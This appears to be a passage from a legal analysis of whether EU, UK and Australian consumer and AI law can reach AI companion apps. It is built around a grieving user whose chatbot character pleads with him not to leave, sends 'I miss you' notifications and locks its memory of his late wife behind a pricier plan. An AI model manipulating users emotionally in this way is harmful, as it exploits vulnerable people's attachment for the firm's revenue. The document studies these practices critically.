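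Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2021) apply this kind of thinking to digital markets. They define digital vulnerability as a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility to power imbalances, and call it architectural, relational and data-driven. In a companion app, the architecture includes a character that can plead whenever the user leaves. The relationship gives the firm influence it would not have over a stranger, and the firm can learn from the data what the user cares about. All of this can apply to users who were not weak when they signed up.

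DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, add that social technology can exploit people's tendency to treat machines as if they were human. They distinguish three kinds of interference, which affect a person's decisions, social interactions or sense of who they are. For instance, a firm could offer paid erotic chat late at night, when users find it hardest to resist. DiPaola and Calo hold that it is wrong both to take advantage of vulnerable people and to make people vulnerable in order to do so.

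They use Replika to show the danger of protecting one group and overlooking others. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, concerned partly about minors, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop collecting Italian users' data. Luka then removed erotic conversation for everyone, which distressed adults who had formed romantic attachments, and posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for people who had come to rely on it. Luka chose to remove the feature for everyone, so the episode is weak evidence against protecting children, but it shows that adults outside any protected group can be hurt when a character changes.

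DiPaola and Calo also describe a man who turns to alcohol after a trauma and is often open to exploitation but belongs to no legally protected group. European law may protect him more than they suggest, because Ondrejová includes addiction among the infirmities covered by Article 5(3).

If everyone is vulnerable, though, vulnerability cannot be a reason to give some consumers extra protection. Courts would have nobody to compare the vulnerable consumer with, and firms could not tell which customers needed more care. Wide definitions create this difficulty even without a theory that everyone is vulnerable. In the FCA's own survey, 53% of British adults showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability in October 2020.

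One reply is that everyone can be vulnerable, but to different degrees, so a court can still ask who is much more exposed than the rest. Another is to regulate what firms do and focus less on classifying their customers. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, wants the DFA to state that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence, the standard of care consumers can expect from an honest trader. *AI and Consumer Protection* likewise argues that reinterpreting vulnerability will not be enough and that the law must address its sources in the design of digital markets.

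The second reply works, but it no longer uses universal vulnerability to decide who belongs in a special group. If most people are susceptible to a well-timed plea from a character they like, courts should instead expect less resistance from the average consumer. The vulnerable-group rule would still protect people who are more susceptible than the average consumer.

### When the product creates the dependence

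Suppose another customer downloads the same app out of curiosity. When she joins, she has good health, a job, plenty of friends and no particular weakness. Six months later she talks to the app's character for three hours every night, has stopped seeing her friends and has twice tried and failed to cancel.

Before companion apps became popular, Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021) warned in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* that personalised marketing could create new vulnerabilities in individuals. *The Perfect Match?* (2025) calls for more research on when marketing based on profiling turns an average consumer into a vulnerable one.

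By the sixth month she has a reasonable claim to be vulnerable. Article 5(3) does not require an infirmity to predate the product, and a gambler's addiction still counts even if a casino encouraged it. But emotional dependence on a chatbot is not an established diagnosis, so a court would have to reason by analogy with gambling or alcohol. The terms "circumstance" in the DFA and "circumstances" in the British Act would avoid that problem, although under the DFA she would have to show that dependence impaired her judgment. Repeated failure to cancel a service she wanted to leave would be good evidence.

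Australian judges have already accepted that emotional dependence on another person can be a special disadvantage. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), a solicitor bought a house for a woman with whom he was infatuated, after she had threatened suicide and exaggerated the risk of losing her home. The High Court ordered her to give it back. Justice Deane emphasised that he was emotionally dependent on her and that she had deliberately created much of his vulnerability. An AI character that begs a user not to leave applies a milder version of the same pressure. But the court in *Louth* could examine one person's lies and intentions, while the evidence against a company may be only a language model's output and a test of how long users stayed.

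*Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013) is less helpful to her. The High Court refused relief to a compulsive gambler who had lost $20.5 million at a casino, because he could make decisions in his own interests and could have stayed away. It also held that the casino could be liable only if it actually knew of a special disadvantage or deliberately avoided finding out, not merely if it ought to have known.

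#### Finding the group

European law requires a vulnerable group to be clearly identifiable, and defining one as "people who have become dependent on this app" sounds circular. Yet Ondrejová concedes that every vulnerable group has vague boundaries, including children and the elderly. A companion-app firm can define its vulnerable group more precisely than most traders can. It could use its logs to list the accounts with several hours of daily use, repeated goodbyes followed by more conversation, and abandoned attempts to cancel.

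A list of emotionally dependent users compiled from usage logs would contain mistakes. Someone who is housebound may talk to a character for three hours a day and be better off for it, so hours of use alone should not define the group. Long use combined with failed attempts to stop is closer to what dependence means. The logs will not always show whether a user has lost friends or sleep, although users often tell the character about such losses.

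#### What the firm can foresee

Foreseeability is easier to prove than membership of the vulnerable group. Article 5(3) depends on what a trader could reasonably be expected to foresee, so a company cannot defend itself by saying it didn't read its logs. Its contract terms should not decide what was foreseeable either. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that the terms of every app it examined implied that users alone were responsible for their own safety. Such terms show that the company wanted users to bear the risk, but they are weak evidence of what it could foresee.

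Rules that require awareness are harder to apply. It is unsettled whether a company is "aware" of a death, as Article 9(c) requires, if a customer mentioned it only to a chatbot and no employee read the conversation. The company can argue that storing a statement is different from knowing what it says. That argument is weak in the widower's case, because the company charges him for software that retrieves what he said about his wife. It is stronger if the information sits in an old transcript that no system uses. Requiring actual knowledge also gives companies a reason not to check what customers have disclosed.

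Technology companies object that a flexible definition would push them to collect or infer more sensitive information. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, reports that many participants at CCIA's Brussels roundtable saw a conflict with data minimisation, the principle that firms should process no more personal data than they need. The information policy think tank CIPL (2026) also argues that rules based on categories such as age or health status would overlap with existing EU protections for sensitive data.

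This objection is serious for an online shop that would have to guess which visitors were grieving, but weaker for a companion app that already needs to store what its users confide in it. The Commission has also tried to limit the problem elsewhere in the DFA. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the articles on personalised advertising and pricing do not oblige traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. But a label such as "dependent" would be sensitive data, and a firm could use it to target its offers. Stopping the pleas for everyone would avoid creating the label.

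#### The months before dependence

Timing is the hardest condition to meet in the case of the woman who began with no weakness. In her sixth month, a court can ask how the pleading messages affect dependent users. In her first month, she is still an average consumer, so a regulator has to show that the messages are likely to distort an average consumer's decisions. If they make one user in twenty dependent and only irritate the rest, the average consumer may seem unaffected.

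A regulator could instead argue that people prone to dependence were a vulnerable group from the start. This argument would require only that the firm could reasonably foresee having such users, not that it could identify them. However, the evidence is too thin to predict which healthy adults will be affected, and a tendency to become attached is not obviously an infirmity, a grave circumstance or credulity. These definitions therefore protect such adults most easily after the harm has begun.

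## Can EU law already reach designs that exploit emotional dependence?

The widower's grief probably makes him a vulnerable consumer under EU law, but that only determines whose reactions a court should consider. An authority would still have to show that the firm behind his AI companion treated him unfairly. It could do so under four parts of the UCPD: the blacklist of banned practices, the rules against misleading consumers, the rules against aggressive pressure, and the general clause for unfair conduct that the specific rules do not cover.

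The directive plainly applies to companion apps. Its consolidated text (European Union, 2026) counts digital services and digital content as products. It defines a commercial practice as any conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, which should include what a character says in a paid chat. It matters little whether anyone at the firm planned the character's pleading. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a single customer the wrong end date for a bill. The EU's Court of Justice held that misleading one consumer was enough and that the company's lack of intent was irrelevant. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2022), the Commission's 2021 guidance also treats intent as irrelevant for dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they did not want to make.

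### What an authority has to prove

The directive leaves the burden of proof to national law, and in practice the authority or consumer group that brings the case usually bears it. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) asks lawmakers to adjust this burden. Esposito and Ferreira (2024), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, also favour shifting it in digital markets, but they think the Court's 2017 *Europamur* judgment rules this out under the present directive.

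Articles 11 and 12 make the task easier. Article 11 lets a court order a firm to stop a practice even if no one has proved loss, intent or negligence. Article 12 lets the court require evidence for a firm's factual claims and treat those claims as false if the evidence is inadequate. If the widower's app advertised that it eases grief, the court could require the firm to produce studies supporting that claim. But the firm has made no claim about its character's pleading, so an authority would have to use its investigative powers to get the test results.

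The authority only has to show that a practice is likely to distort decisions. Esposito and Ferreira call the EU's standards of likelihood "quite lax", but admit that nobody has told courts how to turn behavioural research into a legal finding. They cite a review of social media research in which 10% to 15% of adolescents suffered, a similar share benefited and most noticed little or nothing. It is unclear whether findings like these show that the average user's decisions are distorted.

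The Court moved a little on this point in *Compass Banca* (2024), when it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions but declined to presume that they had. It held that offering a loan and an insurance policy together was not automatically aggressive, even if the presentation might lead customers to think they had to buy both. An authority could therefore argue that ordinary people respond to a well-timed plea, but it would need evidence.

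### Lost time and the transactional decision

A practice that is not blacklisted is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The definition of a transactional decision covers decisions about whether and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, and about exercising a contractual right. It does not mention decisions about using the product.

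The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers' economic interests. If a design makes someone lose sleep or friends but doesn't affect what they buy or keep, the directive offers no remedy, however distressed they are. BEUC wants the directive to cover unfair practices whatever type of harm they cause, which would close this gap.

The Court has read the term "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a shopper went to an Italian supermarket for a discounted laptop and found that it was unavailable. The Court held that the term includes any decision directly related to a purchase, such as entering the shop. The Commission's guidance goes further. *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (Jakubek, 2026) explains that the guidance counts decisions to continue using a service (for instance, by scrolling through a feed),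 to view advertising or to click on a link.

If that is right, staying in a chat after saying goodbye is a transactional decision, and the farewell experiments measured exactly the effect that matters under the law. But Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* points out that the guidance is not binding, and Jakubek reports that national courts still disagree about how broadly to interpret "transactional decision". Esposito and Ferreira infer from *Trento Sviluppo* that the directive covers practices that capture attention. The judgment alone is weak support for that inference, because a shopper who walks into a supermarket may be about to buy something, whereas a subscriber who talks for another half hour has already paid.

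The case against a firm therefore depends partly on its business model. In a free app funded by advertising, longer sessions show the user more advertising, so the commercial link is close. With a flat subscription like the widower's, an authority could instead argue that the pleading stops him from cancelling, since the definition covers keeping a product. The farewell experiments do not support this argument, because they did not test renewals and the line "I need you" made people more inclined to quit. The result might be different for someone who has spent months with the character, but an authority would need the firm's own figures to show that.

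### The blacklist

Annex I to the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority only has to show that the firm did what an entry describes, not that it affected consumers. The drawback is that courts cannot add to the list, which only lawmakers can change by revising the directive.

Some entries come close to covering emotional manipulation. Point 30 bans telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if he does not buy. Point 25 bans salespeople from ignoring a request to leave someone's home. The lawmakers of 2005 treated inducing guilt and ignoring a refusal as forms of aggression, but they were thinking of human sellers. The widower's character is not the trader, has no livelihood to lose, and begs him to stay rather than to buy.

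The "I miss you" notifications fit Point 26 better, which prohibits persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media. Jakubek notes that the Commission's guidance applies this entry to nagging, a dark pattern in which an interface keeps repeating a request. The firm could argue that an invitation to chat is not a commercial solicitation, and that a user who leaves notifications on has not refused them. The second defence would be hard to maintain if the widower had told the character to stop messaging him and it had continued.

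EU law may reach other products more easily. Sciences Po and BEUC point to the ban on false claims to cure illness, which could apply to companions presented as therapists. The ban on falsely describing products as free may also become important. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether handing over personal data for commercial use counts as a charge. If it does, the provider of a companion app that collects intimate disclosures for profit could not safely advertise it as free.

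### Misleading acts and omissions

A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every statement is accurate. Sciences Po and BEUC argue that firms may break this rule when they advertise a companion as having a soul, a mind or real understanding. The widower's firm makes no such claim and tells him the character is an AI.

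The character tells him untrue things, such as that it misses him. The firm would answer that he knows he is talking to software, which is a good legal answer but may not describe how he feels. Teo and colleagues observe that telling people they are talking to a chatbot protects those who decide on the facts, but does less for those moved by the feelings the conversation produces.

An argument based on the firm's motives is more promising. Article 6 forbids traders from misrepresenting "the motives for the commercial practice", and Article 7 forbids them from hiding their commercial intent. The app presents the plea as affection, but the firm has kept the plea knowing that it lengthens sessions. The same rule applies more directly to the undisclosed advertising that worries Figueroa, because a product recommendation has an obvious commercial purpose.

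A case against the plea under the misleading-practice rules is weakest on causation, because the deception itself must change the consumer's decision. Esposito and Ferreira doubt that these rules suit addictive design, since people who understand how it works still respond to it. A widower who knew all about the firm's tests might well stay and talk anyway. Jakubek is more optimistic. She finds the rules on misleading practices more predictable than those on aggressive ones, partly because they do not require a significant impairment of choice, and thinks they could reach some designs that manipulate emotion. She may be right about a false countdown or a concealed fee, but causation remains hard to show for a plea that works even on people who see through it.

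If the firm already planned to charge more for the memory feature when he subscribed, he needed to know that before he chose the app and began telling it about his wife. Not telling him would plausibly be a misleading omission. If the firm decided later, it had nothing to disclose when he subscribed.

### Aggressive practices

Max-EuP 2012's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive* explains that the rules on aggressive practices protect consumers' freedom to choose, while those on misleading practices protect the information behind the choice. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence; if this significantly impairs, or is likely to significantly impair, the consumer's freedom of choice or conduct; and if a transactional decision is the actual or likely result.

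Undue influence, which means pressure from a position of power, is the most relevant of the three methods. Article 9 tells courts to consider factors including:

- the timing, nature and persistence of the practice;
- threatening or abusive language;
- the exploitation of a grave misfortune of which the trader is aware;
- onerous barriers to ending a contract or switching to another product.

The main precedent is *Orange Polska* (2019), which concerned customers who had to sign a phone contract while a courier waited. The Court held that this practice was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier's behaviour made the customer uncomfortable or confused his thinking. Esposito and Ferreira note that Article 9 does not mention discomfort or confusion, and that the Court did not assess every factor the article lists. They conclude that factors outside the list can count and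 that a practice need not meet every factor on it.

#### Pleading at log-off

The pleading has several features of undue influence. The character begs just as he tries to leave, evening after evening. The firm has a kind of power over him because it controls a character he is attached to, although the Court has not yet decided whether affection for a product can create a position of power. If the firm counts as aware of his wife's death, the misfortune factor also applies.

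Esposito and Ferreira go further and argue that a trader's awareness never matters, but the misfortune factor expressly requires it. Still, Article 9 only lists considerations, so an authority could leave that factor out and rely on timing and persistence.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objects that hidden manipulation is not undue influence, because people cannot be under pressure without noticing it. Esposito and Ferreira reply that the directive's wording is deliberately broad and that courts should read it alongside newer EU laws against manipulative interfaces. Even if Hacker is right, a character that says "please don't leave" applies pressure that anyone would notice. His objection matters more when a character hints that it has something left to say. That tactic worked best in the farewell experiments, and it may also be the hardest to prohibit as aggressive.

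The claim against the pleading is arguable. It is weakest on the transactional decision and the word "significantly", since the average stranger in the experiments stayed only 26 seconds longer after a needy plea and could close the app at any time. The claim would be much stronger if the character also pleaded when the user tried to cancel his subscription, because cancelling is a transactional decision on any reading and obstructing it is one of the listed factors.

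#### Memory on a dearer plan

The claim against the memory charge is strong, mainly because paying to upgrade is indisputably a transactional decision. The firm encouraged the grieving user to confide in the character, stored what he said about his wife, and then made him choose between paying more and talking to a character that no longer remembers her. This is a clear use of the firm's power over him, and the pressure comes from what he would lose by not paying.

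A price rise is not unfair in itself. The firm can also argue that the user would not have to lose his own words about his wife, because data protection law entitles him to a copy of his personal data. But a file of old messages is a poor substitute for a character that can talk about them, and the firm knows this because its business depends on the difference.

EU contract law also restricts changes to a continuing digital service. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 allows a firm to make changes beyond what is needed to keep the service working only if the contract permits them for a valid reason and they cost the consumer nothing extra. If a change makes the service significantly worse, the consumer can usually end the contract free of charge. A firm may avoid these rules by waiting for a monthly subscription to run out and then offering new terms, but the UCPD would still apply because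 it covers the periods before, during and after a transaction.

### The general clause

Conduct that is not blacklisted, misleading or aggressive can still be unfair under Article 5(2). The authority must show that the trader breached professional diligence and materially distorted consumers' economic behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to make a transactional decision. This route therefore does not avoid the problem of lost time.

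Courts measure professional diligence against honest market practice, good faith or both. A firm could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors' characters also plead, because a common practice may not be honest. Esposito and Ferreira argue that consumers expect platforms to respect their autonomy, and that designs which exploit the brain's reward system fall below this standard. The widower's firm would struggle to justify retaining the pleading after its own tests showed that it kept people from leaving. The audit of companion apps found one that said goodbye without manipulating users.

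Constant warmth is the hardest design to challenge, even here. Warmth is a large part of what a companion's customers are paying for. The directive allows firms to influence behaviour as long as they do not impair informed choice, and a friendly manner does not pressure anyone at a particular moment. The Oxford trial found that a warm style increased attachment while enjoyment declined, but it did not test spending or cancellations. A legal claim is weak unless the warmth is tied to something else, such as the companion becoming less affectionate when a user declines to upgrade.

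*AI and Consumer Protection* concludes that the open-ended rules in EU consumer law have real potential against AI manipulation but make the outcome of cases uncertain. The outcome is least certain for the designs most closely connected to dependence, because the law was written to protect purchasing decisions. A dispute over a fee fits that purpose, but an AI companion's pleading and warmth mostly affect how the user spends their time.

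### The AI Act's two bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats most chatbots as posing limited risk and mainly requires firms to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that take advantage of people's age, disability, or particular social or economic circumstances.

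Both AI Act bans require a material distortion of behaviour, and the first defines it in words that closely follow the UCPD: the system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The decision can be about anything, so an authority would not have to connect the pleading to a purchase, but it would have to show that the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The UCPD does not require harm, but it covers only commercial decisions. Both laws may therefore fail to cover a lonely man who loses his evenings to a chatbot without making a commercial decision or suffering significant harm.

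The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Sciences Po and BEUC read them to mean that "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use, not to what its developer had in mind, and that the firm must have safeguards to keep the system from becoming manipulative. That would prevent a firm from blaming the model. Teo and colleagues are less sure that responsibility is easy to assign, because developers train models on the responses that users prefer, so users help make a companion seem more caring. This argument is weaker for the widower's firm, which kept the pleading after measuring its effect.

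Significant harm is harder to show. The guidelines accept psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm. But Sciences Po and BEUC infer from the Commission's examples that a companion's manipulation meets the threshold when it creates dependency or addiction that could end in self-harm or harm to others. They object that this tolerates manipulation below that threshold. The widower's three hours a day do not establish dependence, let alone a risk of such harm.

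Slow harm is also difficult to address. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent damage from long manipulative relationships with chatbots, in which seemingly insignificant conversations can worsen a person's state of mind over months or years. An authority that examined any one evening of the widower's chats might find nothing worse than a clingy goodbye.

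Article 5(1)(b) probably does not apply to him. Sciences Po and BEUC read the guidelines as leaving loneliness and grief out of the protected vulnerabilities, although they consider lonely and grieving people the most likely targets of AI companions. He might qualify if he were elderly, disabled or living in poverty. His bereavement would probably make him vulnerable under EU consumer law but not under the AI Act.

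| Design in the example | Claim under the UCPD | Claim under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Memory moved to a dearer plan | Strong | Weak, since the extra cost is unlikely to be significant harm |
| Pleading at log-off | Arguable | Weak without proof of serious dependence |
| "I miss you" notifications | Arguable, and stronger if he has asked for them to stop | Weak on their own |
| Constant warmth | Weak | Weak without proof of serious harm |

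The bans have applied since February 2025, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover have been available since August 2025. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly enforced either ban against an AI companion.

### What authorities have done

#### The Replika case

The only major EU penalty against a companion app came under data protection law. The Italian data protection authority's 2023 order against Luka, the maker of Replika, reflected concern for emotionally fragile users as well as children. Its €5 million fine in 2025 rested on narrower grounds, including weak age checks and the lack of a legal basis for processing personal data. Sciences Po and BEUC also list an inadequate privacy policy. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

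A firm could correct all three failings without changing what its character says. In the winter of 2025–26, testers for Sciences Po and BEUC tried to register with ages below each app's limit. Replika permanently blocked the email address, while Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI let the testers try again with the same address and a higher age. Replika also refused sexual conversations involving minors. Yet it advertised a friend who was available around the clock, and the report found that its immersive design fostered dependency. The tests cannot show that the fine led to the stricter age check, but they do show that an app can get better at keeping children out without becoming less absorbing for adults.

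#### Games and in-app currency

Consumer authorities have gone further against games, mainly where children are involved. In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, fined Epic Games €1.125 million for urging children to buy items in Fortnite with phrases such as "Get it now", and for using countdown timers that misled them about how long items would stay on sale. Epic contested the decision. The blacklist bans direct appeals to children to buy, so ACM did not have to prove that those phrases changed anyone's behaviour.

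In March 2025 the EU's network of national consumer authorities took action against Star Stable, a Swedish online horse game. It objected to direct appeals to children, time pressure and unclear information about in-game currency. The network also published principles for the whole industry, including that games should show prices in real money and should not force players to buy more currency than they need. These measures concerned spending, mostly by children. They would help an authority investigating a companion app for selling virtual gifts to teenagers, but they offer little guidance on adults who spend too much time on the app.

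An Italian investigation is closer to the widower's complaint. In January 2026 Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, opened cases against Activision Blizzard over two mobile games, Diablo Immortal and Call of Duty Mobile. Among other things, it questioned designs and repeated notifications that encouraged people to play often, play for long sessions and spend money. A decision against the designs that encourage frequent or long play would support the view that pressuring people to spend time on a product can be an unfair practice, though AGCM could also decide the cases only on the pressure to spend money.

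#### Addictive platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, deals with addictive design more directly. It requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks that include harm to users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission can act when a platform fails to manage those risks, and it does not have to show that any user made a transactional decision.

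The European Commission has used its powers under the Digital Services Act (DSA) against TikTok twice. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, which gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, because TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing whether it might be addictive. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made the withdrawal binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the DSA through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. A preliminary finding does not establish an infringement, but this one shows that the Commission regards compulsive use as a harm in its own right.

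These duties do not apply to most companion apps. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do, and few companion apps are large enough to be covered. My AI is a possible exception because it is built into Snapchat, which reported 94.7 million monthly users in the EU in 2025. The same private chat could therefore face stricter rules inside a social network than in a separate app. The DSA's separate ban on manipulative interfaces also applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices the UCPD already covers.

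#### Chatbots under the UCPD

In June 2025 AGCM opened a consumer-law case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after the company committed to better warnings. There appears to be no published UCPD decision on a chatbot's emotional design, and Jakubek finds very little case law even on ordinary dark patterns. The first authority to challenge a character that pleads with users to stay would therefore have to persuade a court that staying in a conversation is a transactional decision. An authority that began with the memory charge could leave that question for later.

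## How do British and Australian fairness laws differ in what they can reach?

Under EU law, the claim against the character's pleading is weakest on the requirement that the pleading affect a transactional decision, because an evening of extra conversation may not count as one. Britain has kept that requirement but dropped several others. Australia bans unconscionable conduct whether or not it affects a purchase. From July 2027 it will also ban manipulation that harms consumers, even if they lose no money.

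### What Britain kept and changed

The unfair trading rules in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (DMCC Act) replaced the regulations that had implemented the UCPD in British law. They apply to conduct from 6 April 2025 and keep the European structure. The Act bans 32 practices outright. It also bans misleading conduct, aggressive conduct and breaches of professional diligence, but only where they would probably change an average consumer's transactional decision.

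The CMA's *Technical note* (2025) lists the changes from the old regulations, and several would help the widower:

- Aggressive practices: an authority no longer has to show that the practice significantly impairs freedom of choice.
- Exploiting vulnerability: the misfortune need not be grave, and the trader need not be aware of it.
- Professional diligence: an authority no longer has to show that the practice appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision.
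- Vulnerable groups: the group need not be clearly identifiable, and the practice may affect other people too.
- The blacklist: a minister can add to it by regulation, with Parliament's approval, so banning a particular chatbot tactic would not take a new Act.

The change to aggressive practices is limited, because the Act still defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that "significantly limits" the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A case against the pleading would still need proof of a significant effect. But the firm could no longer argue that it was unaware of the wife's death because no employee had read the chats. The authority would only have to show that the firm could have foreseen having bereaved customers, and the CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025) gives mourning as an example of what makes people vulnerable.

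The authority would probably do better to argue a breach of professional diligence. It would have to show that keeping the pleading after the tests fell below the standard of an honest trader and that the pleading was likely to change a transactional decision, but it would not have to prove pressure. Civil liability doesn't depend on what the firm knew, but a trader who breaches professional diligence knowingly or recklessly commits a crime.

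The Act might cover the time a consumer loses to a product, but this is untested. The old regulations covered decisions "concerning" whether to buy or keep a product, while the Act covers any decision "relating to" its purchase, supply or retention. A lawyer could argue that each conversation is a supply of the service, and that a decision to prolong it relates to that supply. This argument is a little stronger than it would be under EU law. The CMA accepts that transactional decisions can come after a contract is made. Its examples include visiting a shop, clicking through a website and paying a debt, but not continuing to use a service the customer has already paid for.

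The claim against the memory charge is strong. In one example of undue influence from the CMA's *Understanding unfair commercial practices*, a trader starts work on a customer's roof and the customer feels forced to let him finish because a half-finished job could damage the house. The widower is in a similar position after months of telling the character about his wife. The guidance also allows the CMA to judge practices by their combined effect, even if none would have changed a decision alone. The CMA could therefore treat the pleading and the notifications as part of what led him to upgrade, without having to prove that lost time counts by itself.

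### The CMA's powers and first cases

Until April 2025 only a court could decide that a trader had broken these rules. The CMA can now decide for itself, subject to an appeal to the High Court or, in Scotland, the Court of Session. It can order refunds and fine a firm up to 10% of its global turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher.

The CMA imposed its first fine under these powers in April 2026, on the owner of the AA and BSM driving schools, whose websites had left a mandatory £3 booking fee out of the initial price. The company admitted the breach, which cut its fine from £7 million to £4.2 million. It also had to repay more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learners, an average of about £9 each. Few learners would have gone to court over £9, so the case shows how a public authority can deal with small losses spread over many people.

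Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA had opened 20 investigations by October 2026. In the previous six months, it had settled seven cases and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. Most of the investigations concern prices or reviews. Hidden fees are comparatively easy to prove, because leaving a mandatory charge out of an advertised price is unlawful whether or not it changes anyone's decision. In a case about an AI character that pleads with users, the CMA would also have to show that the pleading was likely to affect their decisions.

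The investigation closest to the widower's complaint began in July 2026, when the CMA started examining how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365 plans, including the addition of AI features such as Copilot. A finding against Microsoft could help show what a firm must tell customers when it changes AI features and prices, but it would have little bearing on whether a firm may charge for something the customer has become attached to.

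The CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), makes a firm responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. It tells firms to monitor what their agents do and to fix problems quickly, especially where vulnerable customers are involved. The guidance mainly covers agents that handle refunds, queries and marketing, but by the same reasoning a companion firm could not blame its language model for the pleading.

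When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must put customers' safety and interests at the heart of design. This resembles a duty of care, but a blog post cannot create one. Most of the statement's detail was about disclosure, user control and fair terms. Meta changed its terms for British customers after talks with the CMA. Neither the guidance nor the statement mentions emotional dependence.

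### The gaps in British law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO tested the law of England and Wales against four imagined AI assistants. They concluded that the law provides "no meaningful protection" from the harms such assistants cause, as quoted in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

Two of the four scenarios are close to the widower's. In one, a wellbeing assistant seems emotionally attuned but fails to notice that a user is getting worse, and the user becomes dependent and withdraws from other people. In the second, an AI companion gradually reinforces a user's political views until they become more intolerant. The other two scenarios concern bad financial decisions and wrong legal advice.

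In *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, Smakman (2025) writes that Britain has no statute aimed at AI and that its stricter rules apply only above certain thresholds. An app sold for "wellbeing", for example, is unlikely to count as a medical device. Users who sue cannot easily find out how the assistant behaved in their case, and the standard of care its developer owed them is unsettled. Someone who trusts an assistant may not notice that anything is wrong. Emotional harm and changed opinions also fit poorly into existing legal categories.

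Several of these problems are harder for a person seeking compensation than for a regulator, because the CMA can demand a firm's test results and doesn't need a customer who has noticed the harm. The analysis also predates the CMA's first fine under its new powers. Its point about emotional harm still holds, because the DMCC Act protects users' decisions about products and not their state of mind.

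The widower would have trouble suing on his own behalf. The Act provides for new rights of redress, but they are not yet in force, and the older regulations still apply. The new rights would cover misleading or aggressive practices that were a significant factor in a customer's decision to sign a contract or make a payment. Regulations could allow damages for distress, but only if the customer meets that condition. The widower might recover something for the memory upgrade, but probably nothing for the evenings he lost to the pleading.

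### Unconscionable conduct in Australia

The Australian Consumer Law bans unconscionable conduct in two ways. Section 20 adopts the judge-made doctrine of special disadvantage, which helped the infatuated solicitor in *Louth v Diprose*. Section 21 is broader and prohibits conduct connected with supplying goods or services that is unconscionable "in all the circumstances". The judge-made doctrine does not limit section 21, and the Full Federal Court held in *Quantum Housing* (2021) that the section does not require a special disadvantage. Courts may weigh the parties' relative bargaining strength, unfair tactics, undue influence and good faith, among other things. They can also find a system of conduct unconscionable without identifying anyone it harmed.

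A leading case is *ACCC v Lux Distributors* (2013), which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, brought against a vacuum cleaner company. Lux's representatives phoned elderly women and offered a free vacuum cleaner maintenance check, but the real purpose was to get into their homes and sell them new machines. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Full Federal Court found that Lux had acted unconscionably towards three of the women. It judged the conduct against community values and held that the deception used to enter the women's homes tainted the sales that followed. Lux later had to pay a penalty of A$370,000.

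Penalties have since grown. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered the phone company Optus to pay A$100 million for unconscionable sales to more than 400 people, many of them disadvantaged. Staff had pressed customers into buying phones and plans they did not need or could not afford.

The salesmen in *Lux* presented a sales visit as a favour, much as the app presents a tactic for lengthening sessions as affection. But Lux lied about why its staff were calling, whereas the companion firm openly sold the widower an artificial character. A court would have to find something else that offends conscience, and the best candidate is the firm's decision to keep the app's pleading after testing it.

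The High Court's *Productivity Partners* decision (2024) supports that argument. A private college had removed checks that protected people from mistakenly enrolling in courses that did not suit them. It knew the risk, but the checks were reducing its income. The court upheld the finding that this system was unconscionable. A firm can therefore act unconscionably by making a design choice for revenue when it knows whom that choice will hurt. But the college's managers knew that unsuitable students would end up in debt, whereas the widower's firm has only measured session length. The ACCC would need evidence, such as complaints or internal reports, that the firm also knew about grieving or dependent users.

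#### Conscience compared with distorted purchasing

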